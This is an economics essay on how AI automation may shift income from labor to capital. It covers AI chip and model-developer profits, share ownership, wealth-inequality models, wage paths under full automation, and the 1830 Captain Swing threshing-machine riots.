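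Their own data on AI hardware also fit poorly with an elasticity below 1. Between 2018 and 2024, the price of AI chips fell by 85 percent after adjusting for quality. The stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion to $625 billion in constant dollars, so its value at current prices rose about sixfold. With an elasticity of 0.89, spending would have fallen if firms had only used more AI for the same purposes. Firms must have found many new uses for AI, or invested because they expected to find them. These new uses can lower the labor share whatever the elasticity is.

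AI capital earns only about 1.3 percent of output in the Cleveland model, far too little to directly explain the 11-point fall in the labor share since 2000. But AI can reduce labor income by much more than its owners earn. If a firm replaces $100 of wages with $10 of AI services, labor income falls by $100 and the AI company receives $10. The firm keeps the other $90 as profit until competitors using the same AI force it to lower its prices.

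## Which owners of capital collect the gains?

An AI company that is paid $10 for work that used to cost $100 in wages has to spend part of that $10 on computing, and the data centers that supply the computing have to pay for chips and electricity. How much each company in this chain keeps depends mostly on how easily the others could do without it.

### From the chip maker to the customer

Lerner's rule, which Lehr and Restrepo (2025) use as the starting point for a study of AI pricing, describes how much a company can charge above its costs:

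(P − MC) / P = 1/ε

P is the company's most profitable price, MC is the cost of producing one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The share of P above MC is 1/ε, so 10 cents of each dollar of sales is above MC if ε is 10, and 67 cents if ε is 1.5.

The largest known profits in the chain are currently in chips. NVIDIA, the dominant supplier of advanced AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Of each dollar, 25 cents went to production, 8 cents went to research and other operating expenses, and 67 cents was operating profit. By Lerner's rule, the 75-cent gap between price and production cost corresponds to a price elasticity of demand (ε) of about 1.3, so a 10 percent price rise would reduce NVIDIA's unit sales by only about 13 percent. This is a rough guess, because the rule assumes that a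 company sets prices only to maximize its current profit.

NVIDIA's profit is most at risk from its biggest customers. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the operators of the largest data centers bought $60.1 billion of its chips and related equipment in the quarter. Customers that spend this much have good reason to design their own chips. NVIDIA expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter. It has also committed to buying $390 billion of supplies, more than three years of production costs at the current rate, so a drop in demand would be expensive.

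Data center owners also risk their chips losing value quickly. If an owner buys $50 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years, its accounts show a cost of $10 billion a year, while NVIDIA records the whole sale at once. The supply chain can therefore look more profitable during a building boom than it turns out to be. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value each year, mainly because better hardware replaces it. An owner who wants a 5 percent return would then need to earn $35 in the first year for every $100 spent on chips, after paying for electricity and staff. Data centers can charge more than that while computing is scarce, and a power company can charge more than its costs if it can supply a new site before its rivals. Once there is enough capacity, competition should push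 both their prices back toward costs.

Model developers have grown fast without making much profit. The table combines NVIDIA's results with the Anthropic and OpenAI results reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | NVIDIA | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
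| Operating profit or loss | +$77.5 billion | −$0.6 billion | about −$13.5 billion |
| Per dollar of revenue | +$0.67 | −$0.03 | −$1.35 |

OpenAI's own figure is an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. That excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The revenue figures are not fully comparable either, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

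AI developers lose customers easily. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI then regained momentum with new models and "aggressive price cuts" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the prices of AI models have fallen while their performance has improved, but that AI markets overall face significant risks to competition. According to Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), a company that controls an operating system or widely used office software can favor its own AI, and one that holds crucial data can withhold it from rivals.

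Firms that use AI usually have to pass most of their savings on to customers once rivals have the same AI. A firm can keep the gain longer if it has something rivals can't buy, such as an insurer's decades of claims records.

Current profits are also a poor measure of what owners have gained so far. OpenAI is losing money, but it is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so its early investors are far richer. For new investors to earn 10 percent a year from profits alone, the company would need an annual profit of $125 billion, two and a half times its current annualized revenue.

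### Who owns the shares?

Most of these gains go to a small part of the population. According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest 1 percent of American households held about half of the corporate shares and mutual funds that households owned in 2025. The next 9 percent held a little over a third, and the bottom half held about 1 percent.

These figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which are spread more widely. Whether a worker gains from those shares depends on the type of plan. In a defined-contribution plan, the worker owns the investments and gets whatever they earn. A defined-benefit plan promises a fixed pension, so if AI doubles the value of the plan's shares, the gain mostly helps the employer or government that has to fund it.

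In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in any form, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half, and AI doesn't make a house in an ordinary suburb produce more.

Some employees are owners too. OpenAI pays its employees $2.6 billion in stock a quarter, or about $10 billion a year, which is 0.8 percent of the company's valuation. If an engineer receives $500,000 in shares and the shares triple in value, the first $500,000 is pay for work and the other $1 million is a gain on capital. Such workers can gain overall even if AI later does their jobs, but few people work for companies whose shares rise this much.

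Foreign investors also own part of American companies, so some of the profit leaves the country. A Canadian teacher whose pension fund holds NVIDIA shares gains from data centers in Texas, while an American without savings doesn't.

### How much wealth makes up for a lower wage?

If an $80,000 wage falls by 10 percent, the household loses $8,000 a year. Suppose AI also raises the return on investments by two percentage points. The household breaks even only if it owns $400,000, because 2 percent of $400,000 is $8,000. In general, the wealth it needs is the lost pay divided by the increase in the return:

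| Household's investments | Extra income at +2 points | Net change after losing $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200 | −$7,800 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | −$6,000 |
| $400,000 | $8,000 | 0 |
| $2 million | $40,000 | +$32,000 |

Only wealth that earns the higher return counts, so a family with a $300,000 house and $100,000 in shares is in the second row, even though it also owns $400,000. If the return rises by only half a point, the household needs $1.6 million of such wealth to break even.

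Whether automation raises the return on wealth at all depends on how people save. In many textbook models, it can't do so permanently, because any rise in the return leads people to save more until it falls back to its old level. Caselli and Manning's optimistic result for the average wage is of this kind. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, instead assume that families sometimes lose their fortunes, for example because an heir spends everything. Saving then never grows enough to cancel the higher return. In the simplest version of their model, the return on wealth (r) exceeds the rate at which people discount the future (ρ) by

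r − ρ = p × σ × α

Here p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, σ measures how reluctant people are to let their spending vary over time, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. With p at 4.5 percent and σ at 2, increasing α from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the return by 0.9 percentage points.

Families save part of the higher return, so fortunes that survive grow faster. In the model, they grow at a rate of p × α, which is 0.9 percent a year when α is 0.2 and 1.35 percent when it is 0.3. About one family in ten goes 50 years without losing its fortune. Over that time its wealth, including the value of its future wages, grows by 57 percent when α is 0.2 and 96 percent when it is 0.3. Families that have recently lost everything start again from their wages, so the gap between them and the families that kept their fortunes widens.

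The result is a Pareto distribution, in which a few people at the top have a large part of the total. Its tail index runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means more inequality at the top. In a richer version of the model, which Moll and colleagues fitted to the United States since 1980, the automation of routine work raised the index for incomes from 0.54 to 0.65. If all incomes followed this distribution exactly, the share of the top 1 percent would rise from 12 to 20 percent. The increase in the index is about three-quarters of the increase that Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated from American data.

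That is probably too much to attribute to automation. Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation to explain the whole fall in the labor share, but higher markups and weaker unions may have caused part of that fall. Their evidence on returns is mixed. Interest rates on government bonds fell over the period, but the overall return on investors' wealth rose by an estimated 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The two-point rise in the household example is at the top of that range.

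### More equal wages, less equal wealth

High earners were the most exposed to AI in the British survey data that Rockall and colleagues used for their International Monetary Fund model. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile were in highly exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. The people with the highest incomes also had the most wealth and kept more of it in shares and other risky assets.

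In the model, which adapts one by Moll and colleagues, AI reduces high earners' pay by lowering demand for their work, while higher productivity raises the pay of low earners. AI also increases demand for capital, and because saving doesn't rise enough to meet that demand, the return on capital rises. The highest earners gain more in capital income than they lose in pay.

Rockall and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 100 if one person has everything. In the first AI scenario, they assume AI raises capital's share of income by as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. In the second, firms decide how much AI to use as the cost of adopting it falls by 80 percent.

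| | Automation, 1980–2014 | AI, same rise in capital's share | AI, firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini | +2.1 points | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Wealth Gini | +6.9 points | +7.2 | +13.7 |
| Capital's share of income | +5.5 points | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

Firms adopt more AI in the last column because automating the work of highly paid workers saves more. Suppose it costs $40,000 a year to set up AI that does 30 percent of someone's work. A firm would save $60,000 in wages on a lawyer who earns $200,000, but only $18,000 on a clerk who earns $60,000, so it automates only the lawyer's tasks. In the last column, output grows twice as much as in the first scenario, and almost all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

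The forecast for wealth inequality is more robust than the one for wage inequality. If AI also makes high earners more productive at the tasks they keep, the wage Gini falls by only 0.2 points, but the wealth Gini still rises by 7.2. However, the size of that rise depends on who can invest. In the model, only a tenth of households can own productive capital, which leaves out most people who save for retirement through shares. Workers also can't change occupations, so the model probably overstates high earners' losses.

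A high salary offers little protection by itself. A 55-year-old partner in a law firm may gain more from her portfolio than she loses in fees. A 28-year-old lawyer at the same firm, with student debt and no savings, is equally exposed to AI but has no investment gains to offset any lost pay.

### Could a few families end up with nearly everything?

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue that inequality could grow without limit once AI and robots can do all work. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty claimed that fortunes tend to grow faster than the rest of the economy. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. When the rich bought more hammers, the return on each hammer fell and the wages of workers who could use one rose. This check on inequality disappears if robots can use the hammers.

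If all income came from capital, it would be distributed like wealth. The US Gini coefficient is 42 for income and 75 for wealth, so the income Gini would rise to about 75 even if everyone held the same mix of assets. It would rise further if the gains went to shareholders, because the Gini for share ownership is well over 90. The highest income Gini recorded for a country is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

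After that, the gap would keep growing if the rich saved more or earned higher returns. Suppose one family reinvests 90 percent of its capital income and another reinvests 70 percent. At a return of 5 percent, their fortunes grow by 4.5 and 3.5 percent a year, and the ratio between them doubles in about 70 years. At a return of 20 percent, which might be possible with robots that build robots, the ratio doubles in about 20 years.

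Albrecht objects that other scenarios are more likely. He argues that the labor share can reach zero only if people have no advantage in any task or capital keeps growing without limit. Capital will keep growing only if investors earn enough to cover both their impatience and the falling value of their machines, however many machines already exist. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and investors want a 3 percent return after that loss, new machines must always earn 33 percent a year. If they earn less, investment slows and capital's share settles below 100 percent, perhaps at 70 or 80 percent.

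This makes an endless spiral less likely, but it doesn't rule out a large rise in inequality. Suppose the top 1 percent receive 7 percent of all labor income and 40 percent of all capital income. With a labor share of 60 percent, they get about 20 percent of total income. If the labor share falls to 25 percent, they get about 32 percent, more than halfway to the 40 percent they would get if labor earned nothing.

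The point about depreciation is also weaker than it looks. A chip that loses value because a better one has appeared can still do as many calculations as before, so its owner has lost money but the economy hasn't lost computing capacity. The next $100 also buys more capacity than it used to. Obsolescence does threaten people who put their wealth in a single company, but a family that owns shares in the whole market loses much less.

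Trammell and Patel's claim about higher returns for the rich has some support. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now, and small savers can rarely invest in them. But anyone with a brokerage account has long been able to buy shares in NVIDIA, the most profitable company in the table above. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in November 2026, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Buyers at that price will double their money only if the company becomes worth $2.8 trillion, while its founders and first investors have already benefited from its fastest growth in value. A public company's shares can also fall when the company does well, as NVIDIA's did by about 13 percent after its record results, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026).

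The weakest part of Trammell and Patel's argument may be its assumption that fortunes last. They acknowledge that wars, reckless heirs or strong redistribution could interrupt the growing concentration of wealth, but they expect family trusts and a more stable world to make such losses rarer. In Moll and colleagues' model, by contrast, families keep losing their fortunes at a steady rate, so inequality settles at a fixed level. In the simplest version, the tail index, a measure of inequality at the top, equals capital's share of income. If that share were 90 percent, the top 1 percent would still hold about 63 percent of the total. Concentration could reach that level even if fortunes don't last, but only if capital receives nearly all income and governments redistribute little of it.

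### Countries that supply AI and countries that buy it

A country that imports AI pays for it with money that goes to foreign owners. Athey and Scott Morton model such a country and ask what happens when a supplier can set its own price. Suppose call-center agents earn $30,000 a year and could earn $18,000 in their next best job. AI can do all of their work, and everyone else involved is in the same country:

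| Per agent replaced | AI costs $4,000 | AI costs $17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's loss of pay | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Saving for employers and customers | $26,000 | $13,000 |
| Net gain for the country | $14,000 | $1,000 |

The supplier can't charge much more than $18,000, because the agents would then offer to do the work for less. If it charges just under that limit, it takes almost the whole gain, and the agents are no better off than when AI was cheap. They may be worse off, because they are also customers and now pay higher prices. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm" because workers lose pay when AI arrives and lose again when it gets more expensive.

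In one paper's main model, a dominant AI supplier charges a fee for each use and another for access. The usage fee raises prices, while the access fee keeps some new firms from opening. Limiting only one fee lets the supplier raise the other. High fees can leave the importing country worse off than it was without AI.

Countries that sell office work abroad are in a harder position. If the call center's customers are foreign, they get the saving. For each agent replaced, the country loses $30,000 of exports, gains $18,000 of other work, and is $12,000 poorer even if AI costs almost nothing. Trammell and Patel expect a similar problem in the long run. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because imported equipment made their workers much more productive. If machines can run without workers, a country with many people and little capital loses that advantage.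 Natural resources would not soon make up for the loss, because they earn only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

The fees a country pays to import AI can also change who owns the rest of its economy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country where foreign AI owners receive about an eighth of output in fees and use part of their wealth to buy domestic companies. They end up with around 70 percent of the country's capital. In a country that owns its AI, the same income stays at home, and the main problem is how unequally it is shared.

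An eighth of the United Kingdom's output would be roughly $500 billion a year, over four times the combined worldwide revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their current pace. Wossnig treats an eighth as a cautious assumption, because AI may eventually do whole jobs and its owners may gain more power over prices. But if developers keep undercutting each other, importing countries will pay much less and their customers will receive most of the benefit. Their residents can also recover some of the fees by owning shares in the suppliers, as the Canadian teacher does through her pension fund, though this helps little in countries where people have no savings to invest.

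## What would people earn if AI could do all cognitive work?

Even in Althoff and Reichardt's rapid scenario, people still contribute to most tasks. If AI could do all cognitive work, wages would depend largely on whether machines could do physical work too. AI is getting cheaper much faster than robots are, so for a time computers may be able to do any office job while robots are still too expensive for most manual ones.

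### If robots lag behind

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper, model an economy with two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do remotely. The physical sector covers the rest, including surgery and classroom teaching, which take a lot of thought but have to happen in person. Firms need the output of both:

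Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is physical output, I is intelligence output, and τ is the weight on physical output. As in Yango's model, ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between the physical and intelligence sectors. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, a typical estimate of the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing.

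At that elasticity, the benefit of more intelligence levels off. A delivery company with ten vans can deliver many more parcels by planning better routes, but once the routes are perfect, it needs more vans. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. With their weight of 0.2 on physical output, unlimited intelligence would raise total output at most about elevenfold.

The table shows how this would affect pay if nobody could switch sectors and AI could replace any cognitive worker. Everything starts at 100, and physical output stays fixed.

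| Intelligence output, from people and AI | Total output | Pay per unit of physical work | Pay per unit of cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 440 | 1,180 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 866 | 3,650 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 1,118 | 5,590 | 0 |

Physical work becomes the scarce input, so most of the gain goes to the people and machines that supply it. The exact figures mean little because the weight of 0.2 is only illustrative, and office workers would start looking for manual jobs long before the pay gap got this wide. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) also finds that the extra pay for cognitive work shrinks as AI expands, but that result follows from an assumption that AI complements manual workers better than cognitive ones.

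The evidence for saturation is suggestive at best. Kording and Marinescu point out that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even though computers improved exponentially. But people had to operate those computers, and AI may also help engineers design cheaper robots, which would expand physical output. Still, Kording told Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff," and people would need houses and food even if intelligence were unlimited.

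### Why pay can rise and then fall

In Kording and Marinescu's model, workers move freely between the sectors, so everyone earns the same wage. Automation pushes that wage up by increasing the intelligence output that goes with physical work, which makes physical work more valuable. But it also pulls the wage down by moving office workers into physical jobs, where more people have to share the same tools and vehicles, so each gets less done.

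With the paper's baseline values and a fixed amount of physical capital, the model gives roughly these results:

| Share of intelligence tasks that AI does | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 100 | 100 |
| 35% | 63% | 414 | 133 |
| 90% | 93% | 560 | 116 |
| 100% | 100% | 578 | 107 |
| 100%, with unlimited AI | 100% | 1,844 | 743 |

The wage peaks when AI does about a third of intelligence tasks. It then falls until AI does all of them, because each further step in automation sends more people into physical jobs but adds less to output. After that, more AI can only help workers, since nobody is left in the intelligence sector to displace.

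The peak may be near if the model is right. Kording and Marinescu suggest that ordinary information technology may have automated about 14 percent of this work by 2018. However, they chose two of the model's weights to produce a rise and fall in wages. If physical output has a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise all the way to full automation. They also keep rising if the amount of AI doubles every two years while firms automate the sector over five years. Wages are therefore most at risk if firms automate quickly while adding little AI capacity and few machines for displaced workers to use.

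Manual workers would keep this advantage only as long as machines couldn't replace them cheaply. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which replacing a person takes ten million times as much computing for physical work as for cognitive work. Spending is split equally between the two kinds of work, so labor's share of income falls to 50 percent once AI does the cognitive half. With compute growing by only 22 percent a year, the share stays there for about 80 years and then drops to zero. If compute doubled every year, the drop to zero would come after about 23 years.

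### Restrepo's model of full automation

Restrepo models what happens after that interval. He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work, which it does by controlling machines. He also assumes that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without limit over time.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests that this might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

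In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside AI. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. The principle suggests that even if AI is better at everything, people should specialize in the work where their disadvantage is smallest.

Restrepo answers with an example of bread and wine in *We Wont Be Missed*, slides for a talk on the model. Suppose a person can make one loaf or one bottle in an hour, while AI needs one unit of compute for a loaf and 100 for a bottle. People have a comparative advantage in wine, so at first AI bakes and people make wine. As compute grows, bread becomes plentiful but wine doesn't, and a bottle sells for more and more loaves. Once the price reaches 100 loaves, the owners of compute earn as much from wine as from bread,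 so AI starts making wine too and the price stops rising.

A winemaker now earns 100 loaves an hour, far more than before AI, but the wage never rises further, even if the economy grows a million times larger. If wine were supplementary, its price might stop rising at 40 loaves. People would then keep making wine, but only because they would work for less than the compute would cost. Comparative advantage can therefore protect a job without giving the worker a share of future growth.

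In general, the wage of someone whose work AI also does is:

wage = output from one unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

The compute needed is what the hardest task covered by the worker's skill requires. People who do only supplementary work not done by AI earn less than that compute costs.

### How small could the labor share become?

If wages can't exceed the value of the compute that would replace people, labor's share of income can't exceed

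H / (Q + H)

where Q is all machine compute and H is the compute needed to replace everyone. Nobody knows H, so Restrepo uses estimates of how much computing the human brain does, which range from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. At 10^17, eight billion people add up to 8 × 10^26. The table shows the highest possible labor share for three estimates of the brain:

| Machine compute, operations per second | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 | Brain at 10^18 |
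|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 8 × 10^26 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 10^30 | 0.0008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Restrepo estimates current capacity at about 10^21, based on 2023 figures, so this limit would not yet hold wages down. Reaching 8 × 10^26 would take about 20 doublings, which is 40 years if compute doubles every two years, or ten years if it doubles every six months.

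Estimates of the brain's computing power are a poor guide to how much computing it would take to replace a worker. A computer can add two numbers in one operation, while a human brain may need the equivalent of billions. If AI could do most work with similarly little computing, the labor share could become tiny much sooner. It would fall later if AI needed far more computing than a brain, as it might for physical work. The calculation also includes all eight billion people, although many are children or retired.

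Workers can earn good wages even if those wages are a tiny share of a huge economy. Restrepo shows that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AI. Suppose 1 percent of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to an island and produced everything by the old methods. They would earn what people earned before AI. In a competitive economy, workers who stay must therefore earn at least that much on average, though some groups may earn less than before.

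### How many hard tasks are left?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that wages collapse when machines can do everything. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or recognizing a student's facial expression, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines take over the simplest tasks first. The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

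The next table follows one of their examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labor and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between tasks. The amount of capital is fixed, and output and wages both equal 1 without automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

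Wages rise as long as people are scarce in the tasks that only they can do. Once machines can do 91 percent of tasks, there are more than enough people for the tasks that remain. The rest of the workers have to compete with machines, and everyone earns the same as a unit of capital. Wages therefore collapse before machines can do everything. The collapse comes later if there is more capital. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labor, it would not be complete until machines could do 99 percent of tasks.

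This also explains why the two models are compatible, even though they seem to disagree. The wage after full automation is 1, the same as in an economy without automation, so it satisfies Restrepo's guarantee, but it is 85 percent below the peak. Today's workers already benefit from machines that do many tasks, so they could lose a lot and still earn more than people would in an economy without machines. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a related objection in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They argue that moving from today's partial automation to full automation may not benefit workers.

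What happens over time depends on how many hard tasks remain and how quickly investors add capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Always some, because machines take over a constant fraction of the remainder each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | None after five years | Collapse sooner |
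| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some very hard ones remain | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

AI has succeeded at research calculations in physics, so well-defined intellectual problems are less likely to stay out of its reach for long. But even the best models are still unreliable on simple questions about pictures, so some tasks that people find easy may be among the last to be automated. Wages might also recover for only a few people. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most people's work loses value.

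### Work that people want from people

Both models would underestimate wages if customers insisted on human work. Restrepo doubts that many would. He asks whether someone with anxiety would still choose a human therapist over an AI system that matched the best therapists and was available at any hour. In his model, enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch.

Thompson and colleagues reply that compute can't replace athletes, because human struggle and achievement are the point of sport. Korinek and Suh make a similar argument about "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which society might reserve for people. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even if machines could do everything.

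How much this would help depends on what share of their income people spend on human work. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and pays $60 billion of it to workers. AI then raises output to $1 trillion at the same prices, and workers earn money only from services that customers want a human to provide. Workers would still receive $60 billion if customers spent 6 percent of their income on such services, but they would receive $100 billion if customers spent 10 percent and only $20 billion if customers spent 2 percent.

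The money could also go to very few people. In his slides, Restrepo argues that even an art form everyone considered priceless would provide growing wages for only a few people. This is likely in music and televised sport, where one performer can have millions of customers, but less likely in hairdressing or nursing, where each worker can serve only a few people. Demand for human work would therefore raise ordinary wages most if people spent their new wealth on personal care and teaching rather than on stars.

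### Land, energy and the cost of living

Restrepo acknowledges a gap in his guarantee about total wages. The workers on the island need land and energy, and may have to compete with AI for both. Suppose a farmer grows crops worth $30,000 a year on land that costs $5,000 to rent, and keeps $25,000. If data centers and automated farms push the rent to $20,000, the farmer keeps only $10,000. That isn't enough to live on if food and housing cost $15,000, even though the economy as a whole is much richer.

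In both models, wages could fall below subsistence in such a case. Korinek and Suh find that a scarce resource such as minerals can eventually stop growth and make wages collapse. Restrepo is more hopeful, because AI should also help people produce more energy and make better use of land. He adds that the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still be higher than before AI. But people who don't own land or other scarce resources could still be worse off.

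Low pay in dollars isn't a problem if prices fall just as much. To match the price of AI in Chandra and colleagues' test, a physicist would have to accept $2.33 for up to a day's work. That might be enough to live on if robots built houses and grew food for almost nothing, but not if housing still depended on expensive land.

### What if AI works better in large teams?

The models so far also assume that twice the inputs produce twice the output. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, drop this assumption. They distinguish competence, which is how well a worker does a task, from coordination, which determines how well workers do together as a firm grows. In their main example, the most productive number of workers in a firm is

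1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

A coordination score of 0.75, which most people in the example have, makes the best firm size six workers. A score of 0.9 raises it to about 16, and 0.99 raises it to 174. Above 1, there is no best size, and each additional worker makes the others more productive. Copies of an AI model might eventually score above 1 because they can share their complete working state, while people lose information whenever they hand work to a colleague. The cost of AI work could then fall toward zero in a large enough market, even if no single copy got better at its tasks. This would lower the limit on human wages in Restrepo's model.

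Coordination also helps people, at least for a while. A coder who can barely write and a writer who can barely code are each worth little alone, but a team of both can outperform an AI that is better than the average person. The paper's example has 12 such specialists and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but make teams work better. Pay is in units of what it costs to run one copy of the AI:

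| | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats everyone at coding and writing but coordinates no better | 0.39 | 0.48 |

All 14 people keep their jobs when AI reaches the level of the average person, but they earn less because AI makes their product cheaper. When AI gets much better at coding and writing, coordinators overtake specialists. If AI then becomes better than people at coordinating, the coordinators lose their jobs, while the specialists keep theirs in a small market.

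These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and AI teams still seem far from the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate which implies that ten AI agents working together produce only about three to five times as much as one. But the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the main reason to use a team.

### Sudden or gradual?

For people whose work AI takes over, the path to full automation may matter more than the end point. Restrepo describes two extreme cases. In one, AI can already do the work, but compute is scarce. Firms first use AI where it is most valuable, and workers leave each automated task gradually. AI takes over the last task in an occupation only when workers' pay has risen to the cost of replacing them, so their pay doesn't drop suddenly.

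In the other case, compute is plentiful but AI still lacks some abilities. Suppose tax lawyers' pay rises from $150,000 to $300,000 because AI has made everything around their work cheaper and more productive. Then a new model can do the rest of their job for $20,000 a year. Their pay drops to $20,000 almost at once, unless they have another skill that AI lacks. If compute had been the constraint, their pay would never have risen so far above the cost of AI.

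Competition between firms can also make the change sudden. In one of Imas and colleagues' simulations, people and AI work in the same firm, and the number of specialists falls smoothly from about 4.6 to zero as AI improves. In another, they work in separate firms, and all 12 specialists keep their jobs until AI-only firms become slightly cheaper, when they all lose them. An accounting firm with a stable staff could therefore be close to failure if a competitor without accountants is about to undercut it.

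Thompson and colleagues expect the cost of computing to slow automation. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They also cite a study of computer vision tasks in which people remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. But better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. By their own figures, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute for training language models, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

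Pay for physical and cognitive work may change at different speeds. The main obstacle to using robots is their cost, which favors a gradual change. AI already costs far less than a person for much office work, and the main obstacle is that it isn't reliable enough to work alone. Once it is, pay could fall quickly. The cost of connecting AI to old records and procedures may give employees of established firms some extra time, but new AI-only competitors wouldn't have that cost.

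## Does losing work to machines make politics unstable?

People whose pay drops suddenly may turn to politics as well as look for other jobs. Political instability can take several forms. People may riot, strike or wreck machines. They may vote for parties that promise to overturn the existing political system. Elected leaders may break democratic rules, for example by ignoring the courts or refusing to leave office. A small group may gain so much control over the state that elections hardly matter. These don't always happen together. A country can have violent protests while its constitution stays secure, and rich owners could take control of a government without any protests.

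### The threshing machine riots

The clearest evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from rural England. Farmworkers used to spend the winter beating grain out of its husks by hand, work that could provide half their income in those months. A horse-powered threshing machine made a worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. From August 1830, farmworkers and craftsmen set fires, looted, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents known as the Captain Swing riots. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

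Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one. This difference could be misleading, because farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with a lot of clay had fewer machines. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer before then.

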